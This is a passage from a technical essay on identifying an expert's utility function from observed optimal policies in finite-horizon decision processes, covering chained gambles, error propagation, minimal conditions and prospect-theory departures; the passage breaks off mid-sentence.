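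Straight-line approximations like this are common in work on uncertain preferences. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) justifies them with monotonicity and a Lipschitz condition, and notes that most utility functions in the literature meet the Lipschitz condition on a bounded range. The square root is an exception if the range includes 0, where its slope is infinite. No value of L works for √(2y) near 0, so the observer has to use the monotone bound there.

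### Counting the environments

If the grid contains 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the observer needs as many gambles as there are grid returns strictly between 0 and H, because three gambles together give U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5), and each remaining return takes one gamble. With k bisection choices per gamble, a grid with spacing w therefore needs k(H/w − 1) environments.

With H = 2 and a spacing of 0.25, there are 7 gambles. Each requires ten choices, for a total of 70 environments. For the expert with utility √(2y), this puts all seven values within about 0.0025 of the truth in the worst case. The finer grid with spacing 0.02 has 99 gambles and needs 990 environments. An observer who must choose all the environments in advance would need 1,023 per gamble, or 101,277 altogether.

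The example with 70 environments is badly balanced because the measured values are accurate to a few thousandths, while the grid leaves a gap of 0.707 at the bottom of the curve. The observer would do better to choose the returns one at a time, always splitting the interval over which U rises most. After the three chain gambles, this rule gives 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and then 0.75. It still uses seven gambles in total, but the largest rise in U between neighbouring returns falls to 0.354, half that of the even grid.

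*Adaptive approximation of monotone functions* (2023) studies how to approximate a non-decreasing function from points chosen one after another. Its algorithm, GreedyBox, is optimal up to logarithmic factors among all algorithms that choose points this way, both for each individual function and in the worst case. This result applies to an error averaged over the range and assumes exact function values. The paper leaves noisy values for future work. Bisection gives only approximate values, though the observer can make them as accurate as desired.

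Repeated halving with certainty equivalents achieves a similar balance without a rule for choosing points, because it places more returns where the curve is steep.

### How an error in one probability spreads

An error in a gamble that fills in a single return affects only the estimate at that return, but an error in U(1) affects the whole curve. If the estimate of U(1) is too high by a small amount e, then the estimate of U(G) is too high by e × U(G)/U(1) for G below 1, and by e × (H − U(G))/(H − U(1)) for G above 1. The error is largest at a return of 1 and falls to zero at both ends, where the convention fixes U.

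To see how U(1) responds to the three readings, we can differentiate the formula. Writing K for U(1)(H − U(1))/H, the rates of change are

K/q₁ for the upper gamble, K/(q₂(1 − q₂)) for the middle one and K/(1 − q₃) for the lower one.

For a risk-neutral expert, U(1) = 1 and q₁ = 1/(2(H − 1)), so the first rate is 2(H − 1)²/H. The table gives all three rates for several experts. The expert with a nearly flat utility function has H = 2, U(0.5) = 0.99, U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.01.

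| Expert | H | Change in U(1) per unit of q₁ | Per unit of q₂ | Per unit of q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2y) | 2 | 0.76 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| Risk-neutral | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk-neutral | 5 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 16.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Nearly flat | 2 | 50 | 2 | 50 |

At H = 2, the chain is almost as accurate as the gamble (1; 0, 2) would be if the observer could build it. That gamble would give U(1) = 2q, doubling any error in q. For the risk-neutral expert, three independent errors of the same typical size in the chain combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.45 times that size.

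Long horizons are harder because the upper gamble becomes lopsided. At H = 10, the choice is between a sure return of 1.5 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability q₁ and 1 otherwise. The risk-neutral expert is indifferent at q₁ ≈ 0.056. Overestimating q₁ by 0.01 is then an 18 per cent error, which raises the estimate of U(1) from 1 to about 1.16.

The observer can reduce this problem by choosing different returns. Any return between 1 and H can replace 1.5, as long as the middle gamble does not span more than H − 1. At H = 10 the observer could use 3, with the gambles (3; 1, 10), (1; 0.5, 3) and (0.5; 0, 1). For the risk-neutral expert the rates become 4.05, 5.63 and 1.8, and the largest is about a third of the previous largest. Lazzati and Metelli had no reason to look for such improvements, because their proof assumes exact probabilities and needs returns that work for every H from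 2 upwards.

The nearly flat expert is a harder case. The true readings are q₁ = 0.01, q₂ = 0.5 and q₃ = 0.99. If the observer reads q₁ as 0.02, the formula gives U(1) = 4/3 instead of 1, and the estimate of U(0.5) rises from 0.99 to 1.32. The chain compares the large step at the bottom of the curve with the large step at the top by way of two tiny steps in the middle, and a small absolute error in a comparison with a tiny step is a large relative one. Different returns cannot help here. At H = 2 a gamble spans at most 1, and the flat stretch from 0.5 to 1.5 is exactly that wide, so at least one of the middle gamble's outcomes will always fall inside it. (If the stretch were exactly flat, the chain would fail altogether.)

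When the expert makes no mistakes, even a rate of 50 adds only a few bisection choices per gamble, because each additional choice halves the error. To guarantee U(1) within 0.001, the observer needs 11 choices per gamble for the expert with utility √(2y) and 16 for the one whose utility is nearly flat. The rates matter much more when the readings contain errors that bisection can't remove.

### Chained measurements with human subjects

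Decision analysts have dealt with such errors for decades, because people rarely give the same answer twice. Wakker and Deneffe say that a measurement is chained when it uses earlier answers as inputs. Their own trade-off method is chained throughout. The analyst fixes a probability p and two reference outcomes r < R, and starts from an outcome x₀. The person then names the outcome x₁ that makes a p chance of x₁, with r otherwise, as good as a p chance of x₀, with R otherwise. In expected utility this means

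p (U(x₁) − U(x₀)) = (1 − p)(U(R) − U(r)).

The analyst repeats the question with x₁ in place of x₀ to obtain x₂, and so on. The right-hand side never changes, so the outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … are equally spaced in utility. Wakker and Deneffe accept the chaining because p cancels out when one compares two steps, so the method works even for people who misjudge probabilities. Such misjudgments would distort every reading of q in Lazzati and Metelli's construction.

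Errors in each answer carry over into the later ones. If the errors are independent and equally large, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth value to be three times the error in the first, because the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. As a remedy, they propose asking redundant questions and comparing the answers.

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, concludes instead that the error is largest in the middle of the sequence. He assumes that a person who reports indifference is off by a random amount of utility, with mean zero and variance σ². He rescales the measured utilities so that the first outcome has utility 0 and the last has utility 1. After n steps, the variance of the i-th utility is proportional to i(1 − i/n). With ten steps, this factor is 0.9 for the first and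 ninth outcomes and 2.5 for the fifth.

Blavatskyy presents this as a correction to Wakker and Deneffe, but they disagree largely because they scale utility differently. Wakker and Deneffe consider how errors accumulate as the sequence moves away from its starting point. Blavatskyy also fixes utility at the far end, so the error there is zero. Lazzati and Metelli fix both ends as well, so Blavatskyy's pattern applies to their construction. The error is again largest between the ends, with an error in U(1) having its greatest effect at a return of 1.

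Blavatskyy's variance for the trade-off method, averaged over the outcomes, grows in proportion to the number of measured points, n, because a finer sequence needs a longer chain. Lazzati and Metelli's chain has three links no matter how fine the grid is. Each additional return takes one probability-equivalent question, and Blavatskyy points out that errors in such questions do not spread to other answers.

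For people who may misjudge probabilities, Blavatskyy recommends a compromise. The analyst uses a short trade-off sequence to find the probability that the person weighs as one half, and then finds utilities by repeated halving with certainty equivalents. If all types of question are equally error-prone, he calculates that this becomes the best of his family of procedures at 11, 19 or 64 outcomes, depending on the probability in the trade-off questions. The earlier trade-off experiments he lists measured at most six outcomes. One term in his published proof is twice as large as his variance formula implies in the simplest case, so the thresholds are best treated as approximate. Lazzati and Metelli's expert maximises expected utility and therefore already weighs one half as one half, so the recommendation reduces to repeated halving with even chances.

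Blavatskyy's error model also changes which gamble contributes the most error. An error in utility shifts the indifference probability by the error divided by U(h) − U(l). For the nearly flat expert, the upper and lower gambles each span a utility of 1, but the middle gamble spans only 0.02. An error of 0.001 in utility therefore shifts q₁ or q₃ by 0.001 and q₂ by 0.05. The corresponding errors in U(1) are about 0.05 for each outer gamble and 0.1 for the middle one. The middle gamble is now the largest source of error, whereas it was the smallest when the errors in q were all the same size. An observer deciding which measurements to repeat first therefore needs to know what kind of errors the expert makes.

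Some errors don't average out. In health research, the classic method measures the utility of an illness with a gamble between death and perfect health, while the chained method uses other states of health as outcomes. *Discrepancies between Chained and Classic Utilities Induced by Anchoring with Occasional Adjustments* (Stalmeier, 2002) starts from the established finding that the two methods give different utilities. The suspected cause, given in the title, is that people start from an anchor and only sometimes adjust away from it. If so, repeating a chained question would reproduce the bias. The usual check is to compare the chained value with a direct one, but there is no direct gamble for U(1) at H = 2.

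The observer can still run an indirect check. Any gamble (1; l, h) with l below 1, h above 1 and a span of at most H − 1 gives a separate estimate of U(1) once the observer has measured U(l) and U(h). For the expert with utility √(2y), the correct curve predicts indifference at q ≈ 0.532 in the gamble (1; 0.75, 1.25). If an earlier mistake had led the observer to set U(1) = 1.5, the fitted curve would predict 0.585, and a measured value near 0.532 would reveal the mistake.

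### When single choices are wrong

Random mistakes are most harmful during the search for q. Suppose the expert takes the better action with probability 0.9 each time, however close the decision is. Three gambles with ten bisection choices each make 30 choices, and the probability that all are right is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. If the observer repeats every choice 11 times and follows the majority, the probability rises to about 0.99, but this requires 330 observations.

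Other methods avoid committing to a half-interval after each choice. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent who makes the optimal choice with a fixed probability above one half. The agent's risk preferences are distortion riskmetrics, which differ from utility functions because they reweight the probabilities of outcomes. The observer starts with a finite list of candidate preferences and updates the probability of each after every round. When the agent chose correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the algorithm could make a preliminary identification of its preference after about 100 rounds.

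This robustness depends on the list of candidates including the true preference. When one simulation left it out, the probability of a similar but incorrect candidate converged to 1. Lazzati and Metelli's chain needs no such list, so it avoids this error.

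## What the horizon, the state space and the utility must satisfy

Proposition 4.5 assumes at least three states, two actions and two stages, and a utility function U that is continuous and strictly increasing. Lazzati and Metelli prove that these conditions are sufficient, but they don't examine whether weaker ones would be. At least two actions and two stages are necessary, but the other conditions can be weakened. Two states are enough, and U may be discontinuous or constant on intervals shorter than H − 1. The constructions and counterexamples that show this are not in their paper, but they require only the formula for the indifference probability and arithmetic.

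### One stage, two stages and more

With a single stage, the expert knows each action's whole return before choosing, so U has no effect on the choice. Extra states don't change this, because the next state comes too late to affect the return. The observer therefore needs H ≥ 2.

With two stages, the observer can build gambles, and the chain described earlier uses three of them to find U(1). With three or more stages, two gambles are enough.

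Before offering any gamble, the observer knows only that U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. The chain has to involve both returns. If no gamble involved H, halving every utility would leave all the equations true. If no gamble involved 0, halving every utility's distance from H would also leave them true. But no single gamble can involve both, because its outcomes differ by at most H − 1. So the observer needs at least two gambles, one with 0 as its low outcome and one with H as its high outcome.

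Each of these gambles also involves two returns whose utilities are unknown. Two equations can settle the unknowns only if both gambles involve the same two returns. If we call them x and y, with x < y, the gambles must be (x; 0, y) and (y; x, H). The limit on the span of a gamble then requires y ≤ H − 1 in one and x ≥ 1 in the other, so

1 ≤ x < y ≤ H − 1.

At H = 2, x and y would both have to equal 1, so two gambles cannot work. At H = 3, the observer can use x = 1 and y = 2.

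For any H from 3 upwards, the widest choice is x = 1 and y = H − 1. Let a be the indifference probability of (1; 0, H − 1) and b that of (H − 1; 1, H). Then

U(1) = a U(H − 1)

U(H − 1) = bH + (1 − b) U(1).

Substituting one equation into the other gives

U(H − 1) = bH / (1 − a(1 − b)).

The denominator is positive because a and 1 − b are both below 1. A risk-neutral expert with H = 5 is indifferent at a = 1/4 and b = 3/4, so U(4) = 3.75 / (15/16) = 4 and U(1) = 1, which match U(y) = y. An expert with utility √(5y) is indifferent at a = 0.5 and b ≈ 0.809. The formula then gives U(4) ≈ 4.472 and U(1) ≈ 2.236, which match √20 and √5.

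Each remaining return again needs one gamble. The observer can use (G; 0, H − 1) for a return G below H − 1 and (G; 1, H) for a return G above H − 1.

### Accuracy of the shorter chain

The shorter chain also passes on less error. For a risk-neutral expert, the table shows how much the estimate of U(1) changes per unit of error in each probability. The combined columns assume independent errors of equal typical size.

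| H | Two gambles: a, b | Combined | Three gambles: q₁, q₂, q₃ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7, 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.7, 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.3, 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.4, 3.2, 1.6 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 9.1, 1.0 | 9.2 | 16.2, 3.6, 1.8 | 16.7 |

At H = 5, two gambles give about 40 per cent less error than three. At H = 10, most of the error comes from a, because (1; 0, 9) compares a small sure return with a small chance of a large one. The observer can reduce the error by linking through a return nearer to 1. With (1; 0, 4) and (4; 1, 10), the rates are 4.8 and 2.7, which combine to 5.5. The adjusted three-gamble chain through a return of 3 has rates of 4.05, 5.63 and 1.8, which combine to a higher total of about 7.2.

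### Why the overlap between gambles matters

All the returns that a deterministic policy can produce include the same first reward, so they lie in a window of length H − 1. Gambles inside one window determine the shape of U there but do not fix its zero or unit. To join two windows, the observer needs two returns in their overlap that have different utilities.

When H = 2, the windows from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 share only the return 1, so the observer also needs the middle gamble, whose window from 0.5 to 1.5 overlaps each of the others by 0.5. When H = 3, the windows from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3 already overlap from 1 to 2, so the observer can join them directly.

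Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, use the same step in a more general problem. They ask when a person's preferences over alternatives with several components, such as bundles of goods, follow a total value found by adding up a separate value for each component. Their proof starts with a small region where such a sum exists, adds neighbouring regions one at a time, and rescales each new piece to match the existing ones where they overlap. The resulting total value is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

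Chateauneuf and Wakker also give examples in which a sum represents the preferences around every point but no single sum represents them everywhere. This happens when the domain's shape allows local sums fitted along different routes to disagree. To rule this out, they require certain parts of the domain to be connected. For instance, all the interior alternatives that the person finds equally good must form one connected set.

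Lazzati and Metelli's model assumes that a single U underlies all the expert's choices, so the observer does not face this difficulty. The pieces must agree, and the observer only has to find overlaps that fix the unit. But an overlap does not always fix the unit. Chateauneuf and Wakker assume strong monotonicity, which means that improving any component improves the whole alternative. Together with their other assumptions, this guarantees that every component matters in every small region. For a utility function over returns, the corresponding assumption is that U is not flat on the overlap.

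### Two states are enough

An expert with one action has only one policy in each environment, which is optimal under every utility function, so the observer learns nothing. With one state, every transition leads back to that state, so the process is deterministic and U again has no effect on the expert's choices. Recovering U therefore requires at least two actions and two states.

Three states are convenient because each of the three paths in a standard gamble can have its own state. But the sure return can share a state with one of the gamble's outcomes, as long as the two actions give different first rewards.

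Take H = 2 and call the states low and high. Whatever the expert does at the second stage, the low state pays 0 and the high state pays 1. Action a₂ leads to the high state with probability q and to the low state otherwise, while a₁ always leads to the same one of the two. The process can start in either state, because first-stage rewards may differ from second-stage rewards. This table gives every gamble that the observer needs:

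| Gamble | First reward for a₁ | a₁ leads to | First reward for a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5; 1, 2) | 0.5 | High | 1 |
| (1; 0.5, 1.5) | 1 | Low | 0.5 |
| (0.5; 0, 1) | 0.5 | Low | 0 |
| (G; 1, 2), with G between 1 and 2 | G − 1 | High | 1 |
| (G; 0, 1), with G between 0 and 1 | G | Low | 0 |

In the gamble (1.5; 1, 2), for example, action a₁ gives a reward of 0.5 and then 1, while action a₂ gives 1 and then either 1 or 0. The indifference probabilities and the formula for U(1) are the same as with three states.

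Both actions may lead to the second-stage state, so the observer can no longer tell from that state which action the expert took first. The observer does not need the state for this, because it receives the policy and can read the first action from it.

For longer horizons, if the process stays in its second-stage state until the episode ends, the sure path must match one of the gamble's two paths from the second stage onwards. It can differ from that path only in the first reward, so the sure return must be within 1 of one of the gamble's outcomes.

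The two-gamble chain meets this requirement. In the gamble (1; 0, H − 1), the low state gives a reward of 0 at every remaining stage and the high state gives 1. Action a₁ gives 1 and leads to the low state, while a₂ gives 0 and leads to either state. In (H − 1; 1, H), the states give the same rewards, but a₁ gives 0 and leads to the high state, while a₂ gives 1 and again leads to either state.

For returns in between, the observer has to build up U in steps. Suppose the observer has measured U at some return L below H − 1. The low state can pay a total of L over the remaining stages, and the high state can pay H − 1. If a₁ pays d ≤ 1 and leads to the low state, while a₂ pays nothing at first, the expert faces the gamble (L + d; L, H − 1). The observer learns U(L + d) from this gamble and can repeat the step from L + d. Starting at L = 0, the observer can in this way express U at every return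 up to H − 1 as a fraction of U(H − 1). The gamble (H − 1; 1, H) then determines U(H − 1), and (x; 1, H) determines U(x) for each return x above H − 1.

For H = 5, the observer finds U(3) with four gambles:

| Gamble | Indifference probability of a risk-neutral expert |
|---|---|
| (1; 0, 4) | 1/4 |
| (2; 1, 4) | 1/3 |
| (3; 2, 4) | 1/2 |
| (4; 1, 5) | 3/4 |

With three states, the observer could replace (2; 1, 4) and (3; 2, 4) with the single gamble (3; 0, 4). The third state therefore reduces the number of measurements and keeps errors from passing along a longer chain, but it does not let the observer recover any more utility functions. An observer with only two states can also work downwards from H − 1 with gambles of the form (L − d; 1, L), which roughly halves the longest chain.

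This construction needs rewards that can change from stage to stage, because the initial state is also the low state or the high state. If rewards and transitions had to be the same at every stage, the observer could add a separate initial state to which the process never returns. The low and high states would then each give a constant reward per stage, so three states would suffice.

### If the reward could depend on the next state

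The chain exists because the expert knows each reward when acting. If the first reward could also depend on the next state, a₂ could give a reward of 1 for moving to one state and 0 for moving to another, and the two paths could have returns of H and 0. With three states, the observer could offer (x; 0, H) for every return x and read U(x) = qH directly.

Standard gambles would recover the utility function even at H = 1. Suppose a₁ gives a reward of x for certain, while a₂ gives 1 if the process moves to the high state, which happens with probability q, and 0 if it moves to the low state. An expert with U(y) = √y is indifferent at q = √x, so the observer recovers the whole function from one-stage environments. If the reward could be random, the observer would not need a second state, but the expert would still need two actions to choose between.

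Researchers often replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average over next states. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this leaves the expected return unchanged but alters the distribution of returns. It is therefore harmless for an agent who cares only about the expected return, but can give wrong results for one who cares about risk.

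The one-stage gamble shows how averaging the reward can mislead an observer of the expert's choices. Suppose the sure return is 0.25 and the chance of winning 1 is 0.4. An expert with utility √y takes the sure return, because its utility is 0.5 and the gamble's expected utility is 0.4. If the observer has averaged the reward, a₂ appears to pay 0.4 for certain. The expert then seems to prefer 0.25 to 0.4, which no increasing utility function allows.

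Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, work through a two-period example of a shop with room for two items. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, and each item sells for 8. Demand in each period is 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and each item left at the end is worth 1. Revenue depends on how much stock remains, so the reward depends on the next state. Averaging the reward over next states does not change which policy has the highest expected total. But for a shop that starts empty, it lowers the best achievable probability of a total of at least 9 from 0.3125 to 0.1875.

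The 2018 paper also gives a conversion that preserves the return distribution. Each new state records the latest transition and its reward, and the process gives that reward one stage late. Ma and Yu prove that for every policy in the original process, some policy in the converted one has the same return distribution. The conversion enlarges the state space and adds a first stage with zero reward.

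A process with H stages and next-state rewards can offer a gamble between 0 and H. This conversion gives it H + 1 stages, and H is exactly the largest span a gamble can have in a process of that length with ordinary rewards. But the longer process can also produce returns up to H + 1, so an observer who wants U over that full range must again link several gambles. At H = 1, the conversion turns a gamble between 0 and 1 into the two-stage gamble (x; 0, 1), which Lazzati and Metelli already use to fill in the returns below 1.

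### A flat stretch can leave part of U undetermined

Without strict monotonicity, the expert's optimal policies may not determine U, even if U is flat over only some returns. Suppose H = 2 and U equals a constant c for returns between 0.25 and 1.75, rises linearly from 0 to c below that interval, and rises linearly from c to 2 above it. Each c between 0 and 2 gives a different utility function, but the expert's optimal policies are the same for all of them.

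The reason is that a policy's returns lie in a window of length 1, while the flat stretch, from 0.25 to 1.75, has length 1.5. A policy that might return less than 0.25 can therefore never return more than 1.75, and its expected utility is ac, where a is below 1 and does not depend on c. A policy that might return more than 1.75 has expected utility c + (2 − c)b, where b is positive and does not depend on c. Any other policy has expected utility c.

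For every c, the expert prefers policies with a chance of exceeding 1.75, then policies that stay on the flat stretch, then policies with a chance of falling below 0.25. The ranking within each group doesn't depend on c either. So the full set of optimal policies in each environment is the same for every c, and c can't be recovered from any number of environments. This also holds if U is curved on either side of the flat stretch, provided changing c only rescales those curves.

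Here are the indifference probabilities for two of these experts:

| Gamble | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1; 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.5; 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1; 0.5, 1.5) | Every q | Every q |
| (1.5; 1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.9; 1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (1; 0, 2), which the observer cannot build | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The expert with c = 0.5 would take an even chance of 2 or nothing over a sure return of 1, and the expert with c = 1.5 would not. But this difference in attitude to risk never affects their behaviour in a two-stage process with ordinary rewards, so an observer can predict their choices in such processes correctly with any c. The value of c matters for predicting other choices, such as those between lottery tickets or in a process whose rewards depend on the next state.

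The counterexample extends to any horizon of at least 2. If U is constant at a level strictly between 0 and H over a stretch of length H − 1 or more, no policy can produce returns on both sides of that stretch, and the observer cannot find its level. (A flat stretch that starts at 0 or ends at H is harmless, because the convention fixes its level.)

Shorter flat stretches do not prevent recovery, although they may require different gambles. Suppose H = 2 and U is flat only between 0.5 and 1.4. Returns of 0.5 and 1 then have the same utility, so the usual lower gamble (0.5; 0, 1) gives q₃ = 1, the middle gamble gives q₂ = 0, and the formula for U(1) becomes 0/0. The observer can instead use (1.45; 1, 2), (1; 0.45, 1.45) and (0.45; 0, 1). The outcomes of the middle gamble now lie on either side of the flat stretch and still differ by exactly 1. All three probabilities are strictly between 0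 and 1, and the formula works again.

More generally, suppose U is continuous and never decreases, and every flat stretch is shorter than H − 1. The observer can then shift the window in steps small enough that each overlap is longer than any flat stretch. U takes at least two values on every overlap, so the observer can join all the windows. Strict monotonicity can therefore be replaced by the weaker condition that U has no flat stretch of length H − 1 or more at a level strictly between 0 and H.

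This weaker condition requires the full set of optimal policies for each environment, because a single optimal policy does not show the ties that a flat stretch of the utility function creates.

Flat utility functions also arise in Lazzati and Metelli's work. Their algorithm TRACTOR-UL searches for one utility function compatible with recorded behaviour. After each adjustment, it replaces its current guess with the nearest admissible function. A nearest function always exists only if the set of admissible functions is closed, meaning that it contains its limits. Strictly increasing functions can have a flat limit, so Lazzati and Metelli let TRACTOR-UL search among all non-decreasing functions. Their guarantee also covers experts with such utilities, but only ensures that the algorithm finds a function nearly compatible with the data, not the expert's own U. If U has a long flat stretch at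 an intermediate level, even perfect data from every environment would not determine the value of U on that stretch.

### Jumps and falling utilities

Proposition 4.5 does not require U to be continuous, because the observer measures U at each return with a separate gamble. For example, suppose an expert with H = 2 receives a bonus for reaching a return of 1, so that U(y) is y/2 below 1 and y/2 + 1 at 1 and above. The three indifference probabilities are q₁ = 1/2, q₂ = 5/6 and q₃ = 1/6. The formula gives the correct value, U(1) = 1.5, and further gambles at returns just below 1 show the jump.

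Continuity does reduce the environments the observer needs to a single countably infinite list. The values of a continuous U at rational returns determine it everywhere, since every other return has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The observer can also locate each indifference probability by trying only rational values of q, and there are only countably many combinations of rational returns and probabilities. If U can jump at an unknown irrational return, the list determines U on either side of the jump but not at the jump itself.

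U does not have to be increasing. For example, an expert may want a return close to some target and dislike overshooting it. The observer can then learn how the expert ranks sure returns from deterministic environments, which are uninformative when U is increasing. For any three returns in a window that have different utilities, the observer can offer a choice between the middle-ranked return for sure and a gamble between the best and worst. Joining the windows then works as before, provided that U is continuous and has no flat stretch of length H − 1 or more. But the observer may need a different convention for the zero and unit, because such an expert might value a return of H no more than a return of 0.

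## What happens when the expert does not fit the model

The chain of gambles gives an answer even if the expert does not maximise expected utility. Any three readings q₁, q₂ and q₃ strictly between 0 and 1 determine unique values for U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5), and these values always rise from 0 to H as they should. The gambles for the remaining returns also fit the model, as long as the expert demands a higher chance of winning before giving up a better sure return. An observer who takes only the measurements in the proof of Proposition 4.5 will therefore never find a contradiction. To test the model, the observer has to offer extra gambles whose indifference probabilities already follow from the recovered curve.

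### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes two ways in which people depart from expected utility. One is that small probabilities count for too much in their choices and large ones for too little. An expert of this kind gives the better outcome of a gamble the weight w(q) instead of q, and the worse outcome the rest. In the gamble (x; l, h), this expert is indifferent when

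w(q) = (U(x) − U(l)) / (U(h) − U(l)).

An observer who knows nothing of w uses q where w(q) belongs, and the error ends up in U.

Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, gives the function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from 25 people's answers about gambles for money:

w(q) = q^0.61 / (q^0.61 + (1 − q)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

Under this function a probability of 0.1 counts as about 0.19, and one of 0.9 as about 0.71.

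Suppose an expert with these weights has the utility function U(y) = y, and H = 2. In each of the three chain gambles the sure return lies midway between the two outcomes, so the expert is indifferent when w(q) = 0.5, which happens at q ≈ 0.6455. The formula for U(1) then gives

U(1) = 2 × 0.6455² / (0.6455² + 0.3545²) ≈ 1.54,

although the true value is 1. The observer also finds U(0.5) ≈ 0.99 and U(1.5) ≈ 1.84 instead of 0.5 and 1.5, and concludes that the expert is more cautious than someone with utility √(2y), for whom U(1) is 1.41.

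The rest of the recovered curve has an odd shape. For a return G below 1, the observer sets U(G) to 1.54 times the probability at which w(q) = G, so this part of the curve is the inverse of the weighting function, stretched upwards. The same shape repeats between 1 and 2:

| Return | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered U | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.84 | 1.97 |

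The curve is nearly flat around 1, the return at which the observer joined the two halves. With a longer horizon, the observer could join the gambles at a different return and see whether the flat part moves with the join.

A spare gamble exposes the problem at H = 2. For (1; 0.75, 1.25), the recovered curve implies indifference at

(1.537 − 1.423) / (1.622 − 1.423) ≈ 0.57.

The expert is actually indifferent at 0.65, because 1 lies midway between 0.75 and 1.25. No single utility function fits both this answer and the earlier ones, so the feasible sets for the different environments no longer share a function.

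An algorithm that tolerates small misfits could miss this. Lazzati and Metelli measure how badly a candidate utility fits an observed policy by how much expected utility the policy loses under that candidate, and their algorithms accept candidates with a small total loss. At q = 0.6 the expert takes the sure return, although the gamble has higher expected utility under the recovered curve. This choice loses only about 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 2. The gap between 0.57 and 0.65 is much easier to detect.

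### Loss aversion

The other departure in prospect theory is loss aversion. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman put the ratio, λ, at 2.25. In a standard gamble the sure return is a natural reference point, so an expert with linear utility and no probability weighting is indifferent when

q (h − x) = 2.25 (1 − q)(x − l).

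This table compares four experts who all have U(y) = y. The last one combines loss aversion with probability weighting, using Tversky and Kahneman's separate parameter of 0.69 for the probability of a loss.

| Expert | Reading in each chain gamble | Recovered U(1) | Implied reading for (1; 0.75, 1.25) | Actual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability weighting | 0.65 | 1.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
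| Loss aversion | 0.69 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.79 | 1.87 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The observer can use very narrow gambles to test the model without relying on the recovered curve. A smooth utility function with a positive slope is nearly straight over a short enough interval, so if the observer offers (x; x − d, x + d) with smaller and smaller d, the indifference probability of an expert who maximises expected utility must approach 0.5. For the expert with utility √(2y) at x = 1, it falls from 0.532 at d = 0.25 to 0.506 at d = 0.05. The experts in the last three rows stay at 0.65, 0.69 and 0.79 however narrow the gamble is. A corner in U at x can also keep the probability away from 0.5, so the observer should repeat the test at several returns.

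An observer who suspects probability weighting can measure U without distortion from it by giving both actions random outcomes with the same probabilities, as in Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method. Suppose action a₂ pays 0.2 or 0.1 with equal chances, and a₁ pays x₁ or 0 with equal chances. The weighting expert with linear utility treats an even chance of the better outcome as 0.42, and is indifferent at x₁ ≈ 0.338. Replacing 0.2 with 0.338, and then with each new answer in turn, gives 0.475, 0.613 and 0.751. These returns are all 0.138 apart, and the method makes the steps between them equal in utility, so the observer correctly concludes that U is linear over this range. The observer can then infer from the earlier reading in (0.5; 0, 1) that the expert treats a probability of 0.65 as one half.

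### Tests of the standard gamble on people

Health researchers use standard gambles to value illness, and so have the longest record of checking them against one another. If people maximise expected utility, a chained gamble, which uses other health states as outcomes, gives the same value as the usual gamble between full health and death.

The two values often differ. In *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine*, Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1982) were among the first to find higher values with the chained gamble than with the usual one. In *Patients' Utilities for Cancer Treatments*, Jansen, Stiggelbout and colleagues (1998) cite this result and later studies by Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues and by Bleichrodt that found the same. The explanations they report include the wording of the gamble, the influence of the severe outcome on how patients see the others,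 vague preferences and probability weighting.

In their own study, Jansen and colleagues asked 70 women with early-stage breast cancer to value temporary states, such as six months of chemotherapy and its after-effects. They compared a chained standard gamble with a chained time trade-off, in which patients give up time instead of taking risks. For the patients' own health and the two treatments, the average values from the two methods were very close, but this agreement does not show whether chained gambles match direct ones. The gambles that valued the temporary states used a stay in hospital after a serious accident as the bad outcome, and four patients preferred that stay to chemotherapy. Because the gamble's bad outcome was better for them than the sure one, no probability could make them indifferent between the gamble and chemotherapy. In the time trade-off, 24 patients preferred the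 hospital stay to chemotherapy.

Oliver tested chaining with outcomes that people were unlikely to rank in the wrong order. Thirty students and graduates considered treatments that would leave them with between 0 and 40 years of life in full health, and stated the lowest chance of success at which they would accept each one. Three gambles had 0 and 40 years as their possible outcomes and gave direct values for 10, 20 and 30 years. Seven more gambles used other outcomes.

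If we count 20 years as a return of 1, three of these seven gambles are the ones in Lazzati and Metelli's chain at H = 2. The lower gamble is (10; 0, 20), the middle one is (20; 10, 30) and the upper one is (30; 20, 40). Oliver also had the direct gamble (20; 0, 40), which Lazzati and Metelli's observer cannot build. He found no significant difference between the direct values and those from the lower and upper gambles. The values from the middle gamble did differ from the direct values at the 5 per cent level. So did those from two other gambles in which the bad outcome was 10 years instead of immediate death, and the chained values again tended to be higher.

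Oliver then recalculated all the values with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters to see which correction would bring the chained and direct values together:

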